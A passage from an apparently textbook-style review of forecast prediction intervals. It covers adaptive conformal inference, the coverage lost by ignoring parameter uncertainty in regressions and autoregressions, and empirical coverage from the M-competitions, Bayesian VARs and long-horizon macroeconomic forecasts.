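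Fong and Holmes simulated five groups of ten cases each, with a Bayesian model that shared information between groups and assumed the same noise in all of them. When the noise differed between groups, the nominal 80% Bayesian intervals covered 83% of cases overall, but 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. Conformal intervals based on rankings within each group covered 81% in the noisiest group, where they were twice as wide as the Bayesian intervals, and 84% in the quietest, where they were about a third as wide. When the noise was the same in every group, ranking within such small groups made the conformal intervals 13% wider on average than the Bayesian ones.

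Extrapolation is harder still. Errors from the first ten years of a trend can't be used to estimate the size of the error in year 15, because they are not exchangeable with it. Conformal methods have no substitute for the leverage formula here, and the forecaster has to assume that the trend stays linear.

### When the order of the cases matters

Time-ordered data are often not exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of the 2020 US election night, when *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict each county's vote total. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones, so the early results are not a random sample of all counties. Gibbs and Candès reran the core of the method on about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. Coverage of the nominal 90%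 intervals fell well below 90% around each change of time zone.

They propose correcting the width after every outcome. Let α be the target share of misses, 0.05 for a 95% interval, and let αₜ be the share that the forecaster aims for at time t. She takes the half-width from the past errors as before, but with αₜ in place of α. She then updates:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.00025. One miss therefore cancels out 19 hits.

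The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T outcomes,

share of misses − α = (α₁ − αT₊₁)/(γT).

The numerator is bounded because αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the method issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. The share of misses therefore approaches 5% in the long run, and the proof requires no assumption about the outcomes, not even exchangeability.

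The long-run guarantee can take many years to become tight, though. Starting from 0.05 with γ = 0.005, it allows the share of misses over T days to differ from 5% by up to 191/T, which is still 7.6 percentage points after 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces this limit to 20/T but makes the intervals unstable. Two misses at the start push αₜ below zero, and the next 18 intervals are infinite.

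The correction performed much better in practice than in the worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a standard financial model, refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They measured the coverage of nominal 90% intervals over moving 500-day periods. They focused on four stocks, chosen because the uncorrected method clearly failed on them. Without the correction, coverage for these stocks moved far from 90%, notably for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With it, coverage stayed within the range expected if misses were independent. The correction also kept coverage close to 90% in the election example.

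The choice of score still mattered, because corrected coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès ranked raw errors instead of errors divided by the predicted volatility. The same long-run guarantee applies to both scores, but it does not ensure 95% coverage on any particular day, or even finite intervals. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage at a single time will usually be close to nominal if conditions change slowly, but this result requires a model of how conditions change.

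The method also requires knowing each outcome before the next forecast, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. Someone who forecasts annual growth ten years ahead must wait a decade for the first correction, and then gets only one a year.

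## How much coverage is lost by ignoring parameter uncertainty

A forecaster with ten yearly observations has almost no past errors to rank, so she has to take the interval's width from a model. For a trend fitted to those ten points, she can calculate exactly how much coverage she would lose by treating the estimates as the true parameter values.

### Coverage on the ten-point trend

The plug-in interval xᵀβ̂ ± zs contains the outcome when the forecast error is no larger than zs. Dividing that error by s√(1 + h) gives a t variable T with n − p degrees of freedom. Over repeated samples, the coverage of the plug-in interval is therefore

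P(|T| ≤ z/√(1 + h)).

For the straight line fitted to ten yearly observations, with eight degrees of freedom, nominal 95% intervals have the following coverage:

| Forecast for | Leverage h | Plug-in coverage | Plug-in coverage if σ were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 11 | 0.47 | 86% | 89% |
| year 15 | 1.19 | 78% | 81% |
| year 20 | 2.65 | 67% | 70% |
| total of years 11 to 15 | 3.91 | 60% | 62% |

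For the total, h is the variance due to the coefficients divided by the variance due to the noise.

Most of the loss comes from ignoring uncertainty in the coefficients. If the forecaster knew the line exactly and estimated only σ, coverage would be 91% in every row. She would still lose almost 14 of the 17 points at year 15 if she knew σ and estimated only the line. The interval score hardly changed at low leverage, but at year 15, with σ known, it is 31% worse for the plug-in interval than for the full interval.

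The percentages are averages over all the ten-year records that the same trend could have produced. If σ is again known and the fitted line is exactly right at year 15, the plug-in interval contains the outcome 95% of the time. If the line is off by one standard error, which is 1.09σ, the chance is 81%, and if it is off by two, the chance is only 41%. About one record in twenty produces an error of at least two standard errors, and the forecaster cannot tell from her ten observations whether she has such a record.

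### Why distance matters and the amount of noise does not

A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, which for this trend is year 5.5 and the mean outcome. The mean has a standard error of 0.32σ, and an error in it shifts the whole line up or down. The slope has a standard error of 0.11σ per year, and an error in it tilts the line around year 5.5, so its effect on a forecast grows in proportion to the distance from that year. At year 15, which is 9.5 years away, the effect has a standard error of 1.05σ. At year 20 the standard error is 1.60σ, well above the noise in a single outcome. The plug-in interval ignores both errors, so it has the same width in all these years.

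Making the data noisier does not change the percentages. If σ doubles, the errors in the mean and the slope double, but so do the typical value of s and the width of the interval, so the ratio T stays the same. Suppose two forecasters each have ten observations and forecast the same year. If one's line explains 99% of the past variation and the other's explains 30%, both lose exactly the same number of points of coverage, although the first forecaster's misses are smaller in absolute terms.

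More observations do help, although how much depends on the model. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derive the forecast variance k periods after the end of a record of n observations. For an estimated straight line it is approximately

σ²(1 + 4/n + 12k/n² + 12k²/n³).

For a random walk with drift, the widening factor given earlier makes it about

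kσ²(1 + k/n).

If the parameters were known, these forecast variances would be σ² and kσ². Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that parameter uncertainty makes both grow with the square of the horizon.

However, a longer record affects the two models differently. Suppose the forecast horizon k equals the record length n. For the straight line, the leverage is about 28/n. It falls from 2.65 with ten observations to 0.28 with a hundred, and plug-in coverage with σ known rises from 70% to 92%. For the random walk, estimating the drift doubles the forecast variance however large n is, so plug-in coverage stays at 83%.

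### How the error compounds in an autoregression

In an autoregression, the t formula does not apply after the first step, when the predictors are themselves forecasts. Ericsson and Marquez (1989), in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models*, noted that the intervals used in practice for such models usually allow for future disturbances but not for errors in the coefficients.

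Take yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + noise, where y is the distance from a known long-run mean and φ is the share of that distance that persists from one period to the next. The forecast k steps ahead is φᵏyₙ. If the estimate of φ is wrong by a small amount δ, the forecast is wrong by about

kφᵏ⁻¹ × δ × yₙ.

The multiplier kφᵏ⁻¹ is 1 at the first step. With φ = 0.5 it is still 1 at the second step and falls to 0.02 by the tenth, so the error soon becomes negligible. With φ = 0.9 it rises to 3.3 at five steps and 3.9 at ten before it declines. With φ = 1 it equals k, so it grows with every step.

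The error in φ also affects the interval's width. The variance of the accumulated noise k steps ahead is σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + …), with k terms, and an estimate of φ that is too low makes every term after the first too small. Suppose the true φ is 0.9, σ is 1, the series stands at 5, and the forecaster has estimated φ as 0.85. One step ahead, she forecasts 4.25 instead of the 4.5 she would get from the true φ, and her 95% interval has a 94% chance of containing the outcome. Ten steps ahead, she forecasts 0.98 instead of 1.74, with a standard deviation of 1.86 instead of 2.15, and her interval has an 89% chance of containing the outcome. That chance does not recover much at longer horizons, because her interval remains 17% too narrow even after both central forecasts have returned to the mean.

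An error of this size is not unusual. Cooley and Parke (1987), in *Likelihood and Other Approaches to Prediction in Dynamic Models*, simulated series of 100 observations with φ = 0.9. The estimates of φ had a standard error of 0.057 and were on average 0.038 too low, a well-known bias of least squares in autoregressions. They then forecast from a starting value of 5 and calculated the true coverage of nominal 80% intervals, with σ known. In one method, they used the estimates as if they were the true coefficients. In another, they drew new coefficients for each simulated future from a normal distribution around the estimates, which they considered numerically very similar to Bayesian averaging with a flat prior. They repeated this from a starting value of 0 with the constant raised by one unit in every future period, as a permanent change of policy might do.

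| Steps ahead | Plug-in | Drawing the coefficients | Plug-in, after policy change | Drawing the coefficients, after policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 71% | 76% | 74% | 77% |
| 10 | 70% | 77% | 66% | 76% |
| 20 | 71% | 76% | 54% | 75% |

The policy change lowers coverage more because its effects accumulate. Raising the constant by one unit eventually raises the series by 1 + φ + φ² + … = 1/(1 − φ), which is 10 if φ is 0.9 but only 6.7 if φ is 0.85. In the first experiment, the effect of the starting value fades, so coverage stops falling after about five steps.

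Drawing the coefficients recovers much of the lost coverage, but not all. The draws are centred on an estimate that is too low, so they correct the width of the interval without fully correcting its centre. In the first experiment, 20% of outcomes ten steps ahead were above the plug-in interval and 10% were below it. Drawing the coefficients reduced these shares to 14% and 9%. The starting value of 5 is more than two standard deviations from the mean of such a series, so this is a harder test than a typical forecast.

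In a larger simulation, Helske and Nyblom generated 50,000 series of 30 observations for each setting and aimed for 90% coverage. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the plug-in interval covered less than 88% of outcomes at every value of φ they tried. The regression formula gives almost the same coverage at the average leverage of 2/30, although its assumptions don't hold exactly when past outcomes serve as predictors. The flat-prior t interval covered close to 90% of outcomes, and even at φ = 0.9 it covered 89.4%.

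At long horizons, coverage depended on how the series moved. In second-order autoregressions whose shocks faded slowly, the plug-in intervals had very poor coverage, and coverage of the Bayesian intervals also fell below 90%. In series that tended to alternate around their mean, coverage changed little with the horizon. It reached or slightly exceeded 90% for the Bayesian intervals and remained clearly below 90% for the plug-in intervals.

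Helske and Nyblom also calculated the expected coverage for the models they had fitted to 40 years of British and Spanish GDP growth, assuming the models were right. For the United Kingdom, where the estimated φ was 0.35, plug-in coverage was 88% both one and ten years ahead. For Spain, where φ was estimated at 0.65, plug-in coverage was 88% one year ahead and 85% ten years ahead. Bayesian coverage was between 89% and 91% for both countries.

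The choice of prior had little effect on this average coverage but changed one of the forecasts considerably. Ten years ahead, the upper end of Spain's 90% interval for growth was 7.5% with the plug-in, 8.0% with the flat prior and 9.8% with a version of Jeffreys's prior. Helske and Nyblom traced the last figure to the first observation in the Spanish record, which was so far from the mean that the analysis gave extra weight to large values of φ. They preferred the flat prior in this case.

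### Holt-Winters forecasts of short seasonal series

Many businesses forecast sales with the additive Holt-Winters method, which keeps running estimates of a series' level, growth rate and seasonal factors. After each observation, it corrects each estimate by a fraction of the latest forecast error. Three smoothing constants set these fractions. Snyder and colleagues compared plug-in intervals for this method with intervals from a Bayesian simulation that draws the smoothing constants and the noise variance from an approximate posterior.

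For quarterly data, they varied four features of the series: its length (16, 36 or 72 observations), the strength of the seasonal pattern (none or strong), the standard deviation of the noise (5 or 20) and the smoothing constants (all zero, moderate, or a level that adjusts very fast). This gave 36 combinations. They generated ten series from each, forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and computed intervals at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. They divided each interval's coverage by its nominal level, so 100 means that the two agree. The averages for normal noise were:

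| Quarterly observations | Plug-in | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68 | 89 |
| 36 | 83 | 91 |
| 72 | 92 | 95 |

For nominal 95% intervals, this amounts to average coverage across all three lengths of about 76% for the plug-in and 86% for the Bayesian simulation. The gap between the methods shrank from 21 points to 3 as the record grew, which fits Chatfield's advice that parameter uncertainty matters mainly in series shorter than about 50 observations. Coverage also fell at the longer horizon, with the plug-in index dropping from 88 one quarter ahead to 78 eight quarters ahead, and the Bayesian index from 97 to 88. Quadrupling the standard deviation of the noise barely changed either index, as in the regression.

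The Bayesian intervals also fell short, especially in the shortest series. Part of the reason may be that Snyder and colleagues held the starting level, growth rate and seasonal factors fixed at their estimates, which left out the uncertainty in them, because varying them made the calculations unstable. These estimates came from the first three years of data, which is 12 of the 16 observations in the shortest series. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Bayesian index was lowest, at 86, when the level adjusted fastest and its starting value mattered least. The normal approximation they used for the posterior of the smoothing constants may also be poor with 16 observations.

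They preferred to judge the methods by median coverage, which with 16 observations was 72 percent for the plug-in and 96 percent for the Bayesian simulation. The averages are lower because a minority of the series produced intervals that were far too narrow. A forecaster doesn't know whether her series belongs to that minority, so the average is the better guide to how often her interval will contain the outcome. Each average comes from only 120 simulated series, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the gap at 16 observations is much too large for that.

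In monthly data with 36 observations, the index was 76 for the plug-in method and 96 for the Bayesian simulation. With 72 observations, it was 90 for the plug-in method and 95 for the simulation. The shorter series covers three years, so it has only three observations of each seasonal factor.

### Sixteen presidential elections

Political scientists who forecast US presidential elections from the economy and the president's popularity have about as few cases as the shortest series in that simulation. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most such forecasts overstate how much we can learn from history about the next election, and that forecasters generally overlook uncertainty in the coefficients, the choice of model, and the translation of popular votes into electoral votes. They built a Bayesian model of state results that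 allows for all three and applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. They concluded that, with predictors of typical strength, a 95% interval should extend about 7 percentage points either side of the forecast for the national vote and about 10 points for a state.

It is hard to predict the winner from an interval that wide. If the forecast is 52% of the vote, the interval runs from a clear defeat at 45% to a landslide at 59%. The first section's simple regression of the vote on economic growth, which also used 16 elections, gives a similar interval of about 8 points either side.

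Published forecasts have been much more confident. Linzer (2014), in *The Future of Election Forecasting*, reviews twelve regression forecasts of the 2012 election, only seven of which predicted Barack Obama's victory. Two gave him a 10% or 11% chance. Linzer says such low probabilities badly understate the uncertainty in both the coefficients and the choice of model.

A central forecast and a chance of winning together determine the width of the prediction interval. Suppose one of the pessimistic forecasts had put Obama at 47.5% of the two-party vote (an invented figure). For his chance of passing 50% to be 10%, the predictive distribution must have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so its 95% interval extends 3.8 points either side. If the interval instead extends 7 points either side, as Lauderdale and Linzer's does, the same central forecast gives him a 24% chance.

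Parameter uncertainty explains only part of that difference. A regression with a constant and three predictors, fitted to 16 elections, has an average leverage of 0.25 and 12 degrees of freedom. Its full interval is 24% wider than the plug-in one, which would turn 3.8 points into 4.7. The rest would have to come from the choice of model or weaker predictors. The plug-in interval would cover 89% of outcomes in an average year, and 81% in a year so unlike the others that its leverage is 1.

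Splitting election results by state adds little independent data. A regression with 50 states and 16 elections has 800 rows but only 16 values of national economic growth, and those 16 values determine how well the growth coefficient can be estimated. States also tend to swing together. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, warn that ten elections do not amount to 500 independent data points, and Grimmer, Knox and Westwood likewise find that state results add few effective observations.

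Election results can't show whether 7 points is the right width because, as Gelman and his co-authors point out, a 1-in-20 miss should happen only once in 80 years of presidential elections. Obama's victory is not strong evidence against the two pessimistic forecasts either, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen and two forecasts of the same election are hardly independent. The case for wider intervals here depends mostly on the arithmetic of small samples.

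### When the predictors are forecasts too

Even an interval that averages over the coefficients normally treats the predictors as known. Tashman gives this as the reason regression intervals are especially likely to be too narrow. Forecasters often deal with unknown predictors by assuming a scenario, such as income growth of 1% a quarter. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* notes that the resulting intervals leave out uncertainty about whether the scenario will come true.

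With one uncertain predictor, the extra variance is easy to calculate. If the forecaster's distribution for the future predictor has variance v, independent of her uncertainty about the slope b, the variance of the predictive distribution increases by

v × (b̂² + Var(b)),

where b̂ is the estimated slope and Var(b) its posterior variance. The first term is usually much the larger.

In the election regression, each additional point of economic growth raises the predicted vote share by about 3 points, and the predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 4.1 points if growth is known. Several years ahead, growth itself might be uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would raise the standard deviation for the vote to about 6.1. A 95% interval calculated as though growth were known would then cover only about 81% of outcomes, even if it fully accounted for uncertainty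 in the coefficients.

Unlike error in the coefficients, error in the predictor's future value does not disappear with a longer record, because even if we knew the slope exactly, we would not know next year's growth. When the predictor is strong relative to the noise, the model fits the past well, but a wrong guess about the predictor's future value also adds more error to the prediction.

*The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 election took a similar shortcut. It used the latest economic and political conditions without modelling how they might change before election day, according to Gelman and colleagues, who include a member of the magazine's staff. They expected that modelling those changes would have made the forecast less confident of a Biden victory in the early months of the campaign.

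### When the omission matters

For a linear regression, a short formula gives a good approximation to the loss. When leverage is low, the uncertain coefficients cost about 11.5h percentage points of coverage at the 95% level. Expanding the t distribution around the normal gives a second term for the uncertain noise variance, and the total is

loss in percentage points ≈ 11.5h + 28/(n − p).

| Forecast | n − p | h | Coverage by this rule | Exact coverage |
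|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful, after 4.8 minutes | 105 | 0.025 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 5 coefficients, 100 observations, average point | 95 | 0.05 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 16 elections, three predictors, average year | 12 | 0.25 | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 60 lag coefficients, 80 quarters, average point | 20 | 0.75 | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| ten-point trend, year 15 | 8 | 1.19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| ten-point trend, year 20 | 8 | 2.65 | 61.0% | 66.5% |

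The exact figures assume fixed predictors and normal noise, so they are only approximate for the equation with 60 lags. The rule overestimates the loss of coverage at very high leverage, though coverage there is still far too low.

A forecaster who plugs in her estimates loses no more than about one percentage point of coverage if the leverage h is below 0.05 and n − p is above 60. Because h averages p/n over the data, the first condition requires about 20 observations per coefficient for a typical case, and more for an unusual one. With only one or two coefficients, the second condition is harder to meet, because uncertainty about the noise variance then reduces coverage at an average point more than uncertainty about the coefficients does. If h is 0.5, she loses more than 5 points even if she knows the noise variance exactly. She should therefore calculate h for the case she wants to forecast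 rather than rely on the size of the data set alone. If she also has to forecast a predictor, she can add b̂²v/σ² to h to see how much coverage she would lose by treating it as known.

Autoregressions have no equally simple rule beyond one step ahead. Helske and Nyblom found that plug-in coverage ten steps ahead was roughly right with 100 observations and φ = 0.5. Cooley and Parke used the same series length and horizon, but with φ = 0.9 and a distant starting value, and their 80% intervals contained the future value only 70% of the time. Helske and Nyblom thought a general guideline would take a massive simulation effort, because the loss of coverage depends on the length of the series, the horizon, the order of the model and the coefficients.

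## How often 95% intervals have contained the outcome

The calculations and simulations so far assume that we know how the data were generated. With real series we don't, so we can only judge intervals by issuing forecasts and counting how many later outcomes fall outside them. For ordinary time-series methods, nominal 95% intervals have often contained only 70% to 90% of outcomes. The record for Bayesian linear models is more mixed, and some of their intervals have been far too wide.

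### How many misses are too many

A correct 95% interval misses 2.5 of 50 independent outcomes on average, but it misses five or more about one time in ten. Coverage of 90% over 50 forecasts is therefore weak evidence that an interval is too narrow. A test that rejects the interval after six or more misses in 50 will wrongly reject a correct one less than 4% of the time, but it will detect true coverage of 90% only 38% of the time. With 200 forecasts and rejection at 16 or more misses, that detection rate rises to about 86%.

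The errors of real forecasts are seldom independent. Krüger and Plett (2024) point out in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* that two forecast errors are typically dependent when the periods between forecast and outcome overlap. Their German data contain 1,307 forecasts of annual GDP growth but only 32 target years, and an unexpected recession causes errors in all the earlier forecasts for that year.

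Suppose a series follows a random walk, and each year someone forecasts its level two years ahead. Consecutive forecast errors share one of their two yearly shocks, so their correlation is 0.5. Even if the 95% intervals are exactly right, the interval after a miss has about an 18% chance of missing too. The long-run share of misses is still 5%, but measuring it takes more forecasts than it would if the errors were independent.

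### Testing for clustered misses

Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether misses come in clusters. For forecasts one period ahead, a good interval should miss with the right frequency, and the misses should be independent. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) names these conditions after Christoffersen. If misses tend to follow misses, the forecaster could have widened the interval after a miss but didn't.

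The tester counts how often a miss follows a hit and how often a miss follows a miss. She then compares two descriptions of the record. One uses a separate probability of a miss in each situation, a after a hit and b after a miss, and the other uses a single probability p throughout. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × [log L(a, b) − log L(p)],

where L is the probability of the observed sequence of hits and misses, with a, b and p set to the observed shares. If the misses are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in a long record.

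For example, suppose six of 100 intervals miss, in two runs of three. Coverage is 94%, and a similar likelihood-ratio test of coverage alone gives 0.2, which is no evidence of a problem. But only two of the 93 forecasts that follow a hit are misses, compared with four of the six that follow a miss. LR is 18.3, so the misses are clearly clustered. If all six had been isolated, LR would have been 0.8. Christoffersen adds the coverage statistic to the clustering statistic for a joint test, with a threshold of 5.99.

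The test compares only neighbouring forecasts, so it can overlook slower patterns. It can also reject a good interval when forecasts overlap, as in the random-walk example. Askanazi and his co-authors note that for forecasts k periods ahead, misses up to k − 1 periods apart can be dependent even when the intervals are good. Testing only every k-th forecast avoids this problem but leaves far fewer forecasts to test.

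### Comparing intervals of different widths

Coverage tests ignore an interval's width, but the interval score accounts for it. Krüger and Plett's results suggest that someone who predicts in mid-September that German GDP will grow by 1.7% next year should attach an 80% interval of about −0.3% to 3.7%. Another forecaster might give an interval of 0.7% to 2.7%. At the 80% level, the score adds a penalty of 10 for each percentage point by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

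| Actual growth | Score, −0.3% to 3.7% | Score, 0.7% to 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2% | 4 | 7 |
| −0.8% | 9 | 17 |

The rival gains a two-point advantage in each year that both intervals contain the outcome, but loses it if growth falls just 0.4 points outside the narrower interval.

The penalty depends on how far the outcome falls outside the interval because a fixed penalty per miss can reward absurd intervals. If each miss added 20 to the score regardless of its size, the best interval for a normal outcome with a standard deviation above 8 would have zero width, since widening it would add more to the score than preventing misses would remove. Askanazi and colleagues discuss this problem as the Casella paradox. They also note that the interval score favours intervals with equal probability in each tail, so it penalises a forecaster who reports the shortest 95% interval from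 a skewed distribution. They prefer to compare whole predictive distributions. This objection doesn't apply to the symmetric t intervals of a linear model, because the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest.

### The M-competitions

In 1982, Spyros Makridakis organised the first M-competition, in which forecasters applied different methods to 1,001 mostly business and economic series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987), which he co-wrote, found that the share of observations outside the intervals was close to its theoretical value in the period used to fit the models, but much higher in the forecast period for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

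Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, reports coverage for the same series. He fitted exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually levels off, and measured the model's forecast errors at each horizon within the fitting period. Each interval was the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of these errors. The widths are empirical, but like those of plug-in intervals they leave out parameter uncertainty, because the errors come from the data used to estimate the model. The nominal 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one step ahead, 72% six steps ahead and 78% over all horizons.

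In a sample of 111 of the series, Gardner also grouped the results by the length of the record:

| Observations used for fitting | Number of series | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| under 20 | 17 | 57% |
| 20–29 | 6 | 80% |
| 30–39 | 16 | 81% |
| 40–49 | 13 | 76% |
| 50–59 | 16 | 80% |
| over 60 | 43 | 80% |

Coverage stays near 80% from 20 observations onwards, whereas it should keep rising with longer records if parameter uncertainty were the main problem. The 43 longest series supplied 754 forecasts, but all the forecasts for a series came from a single fit, so they may contain little more information than 43 independent forecasts. The standard error of coverage for these series could then be as large as six percentage points, which is still well below the roughly 15-point shortfall from 95%.

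The leverage formula gives a rough idea of how much parameter uncertainty could explain. If the errors were normal, coverage of 80% would mean that their standard deviation was about 1.5 times the value used to build the interval. Uncertain coefficients alone would cause this only if the leverage h were about 1.4. A straight line fitted to 60 observations has a leverage of only about 0.15 when extended by 18. Gardner's model isn't a straight line, and his seasonal models had more parameters, but 0.15 is far below 1.4.

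Parameter uncertainty matters more in the shortest series. Nine of the 20 annual series had only 13 observations for fitting. Under the regression formula, a 95% plug-in interval from a straight line fitted to 13 points covers 82% of outcomes six years ahead. Actual coverage in series with fewer than 20 observations was 57%, so something besides parameter uncertainty lowered coverage even there.

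Gardner's explanation is that the errors were not normal and grew after the fitting period, partly because trends changed direction. In one quarterly series whose trend changed drastically, the normal interval contained only three of the last eight observations. He instead used Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most 5% of any distribution with finite variance lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its mean. The resulting intervals are 2.3 times as wide as the normal ones and contained 96.4% of outcomes across the 1,001 series. Gardner concedes that this may not work as well on other data. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if the intervals use the true standard deviation of the future errors. His errors grew after the fitting period, so the close match to 95% was partly luck.

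Plug-in intervals did no better than Gardner's normal ones. Gardner cites a study in which nominal 95% intervals from ARMA models (ARIMA without differencing) contained only about 80% of outcomes in the same 111 series. The 71% coverage that Hyndman reports on Hyndsight comes from a 2002 test in which he and his co-authors applied exponential smoothing models to held-out data. Coverage in that test ranged from 71% to 87%.

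*The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) describes the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series and encouraged entrants to submit intervals as well as point forecasts. The organisers reported that the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also had coverage close to 95%, while most of the other entries had intervals that were too narrow. One of the two combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The other, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, combined standard forecasting methods using weights that depended on features of the series. Neither was a Bayesian linear model, and both learned from many series at once, which a forecaster with a single short record cannot do.

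Intervals from a single model can also come close to 95% coverage in stable conditions. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* reports that, across 23 countries in 2016–2018, nominal 95% intervals from a model of death counts covered 93% of outcomes, while two kinds of empirical interval covered 91% and 86%. But the model-based intervals covered 85% of outcomes in winter and 99% in autumn. The empirical intervals with 91% coverage had a slightly better average interval score than the model-based intervals (0.346 against 0.365), although they missed more often.

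### Bayesian forecasts of the US economy

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a set of linear regressions that forecasts several variables from the recent values of all of them. Zellner's example was a VAR with 60 lag coefficients in each equation. *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Clark, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) tested Bayesian VARs on US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate. For every quarter from 1985 to 2008, Clark estimated the models from the data available at the time and issued 70% intervals.

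He also used simpler Bayesian autoregressions, which forecast each variable from its own past. These had flat priors on the coefficients, except for inflation, where he fixed the coefficients in advance. He ran each kind of model with constant noise variance and again with stochastic volatility, in which the logarithm of the variance follows a random walk:

log σ²ₜ = log σ²ₜ₋₁ + shock.

In the second version, each simulated future includes its own path for the variance, so the intervals are wider in turbulent times than in calm ones. The table gives the coverage of the nominal 70% intervals one quarter ahead. The vector autoregressions in the table, which Clark estimated from the latest 20 years of data, also have priors on the variables' long-run averages.

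| Variable | Autoregression, constant variance | Autoregression, changing variance | Vector autoregression, constant variance | Vector autoregression, changing variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 95% | 72% | 85% | 71% |
| unemployment | 88% | 68% | 84% | 73% |
| inflation | 86% | 65% | 74% | 72% |
| federal funds rate | 95% | 73% | 91% | 79% |

With 95 independent forecasts, a coverage of 70% has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so most of the constant-variance intervals were clearly too wide. The US economy had become much calmer in the mid-1980s, but the models still used data from the turbulent earlier years. The autoregression for GDP growth always used data back to 1961. Vector autoregressions estimated from 1961 onwards did worse than those in the table, with coverage of 84% to 95%. Letting the variance change brought most of the figures close to 70%.

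Parameter uncertainty had little to do with these errors. The autoregression for growth has three coefficients and was always fitted to at least about 95 quarters. By the formula for small leverage, leaving out coefficient uncertainty would have lowered coverage by less than one percentage point. Here, the coverage of a plug-in interval would have been slightly closer to 70% than that of the full Bayesian one.

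Coverage close to 70% could also be misleading. Two years ahead, the intervals from one of Clark's constant-variance vector autoregressions contained 70.5% of outcomes for the federal funds rate, but 27.3% fell below the interval and only 2.2% fell above it. The model kept overpredicting the rate, and its intervals were probably also too wide, which brought coverage back close to 70%.

Successive interest-rate errors were still correlated even when the model allowed volatility to change. The correlation was about 0.5 after Clark scaled each one-quarter-ahead error by the forecast's own uncertainty, so a forecaster could have used the last error to improve the next forecast.

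Coverage was much harder to judge for the longer forecasts because they overlap. One quarter ahead, coverage of 80% for the federal funds rate in one model had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a correct interval would produce a deviation at least this large only 1.5% of the time. Two years ahead, almost the same coverage for unemployment in another model had a p-value of 0.24. Clark treats these p-values as a rough guide because the theory behind Christoffersen's test ignores errors in the estimated parameters.

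### Forecasts for ten to fifty years

Some policies depend on much longer forecasts, such as the US Social Security Administration's projections of economic variables 75 years ahead. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 annual series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries. They forecast each variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They made the first forecasts from 48 years of data and repeated the exercise each year after that.

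One of their six models is Bayesian. It averages over the persistence of shocks, which is often a crucial parameter in linear regressions, though this model is not one. The prior gives equal weight to eight values of this parameter, from shocks that fade quickly to shocks that never fade, and the predictive distribution is a weighted average of eight t distributions. The other models in the table use a formula to produce intervals based on the normal distribution. One treats the years as independent draws around a constant mean, one is a first-order autoregression and one is a random walk.

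The table shows the median coverage of nominal 68% intervals. "Stable" variables, such as growth and inflation, tend to return to a mean, while "persistent" ones, such as interest rates, may not.

| Model | Stable, 10 years | Stable, 25 years | Stable, 50 years | Persistent, 10 years | Persistent, 25 years | Persistent, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
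| autoregression | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |

For stable variables, intervals from the Bayesian model and the autoregression contained the outcome close to 68% of the time at horizons of up to 25 years. The random walk's intervals were far too wide for these variables but did best for persistent ones. The Bayesian intervals were too narrow for persistent variables, even though they included uncertainty about persistence. One likely reason is that the prior gives only one eighth of its weight to shocks that never fade, and 48 years of data may not be enough to outweigh the prior.

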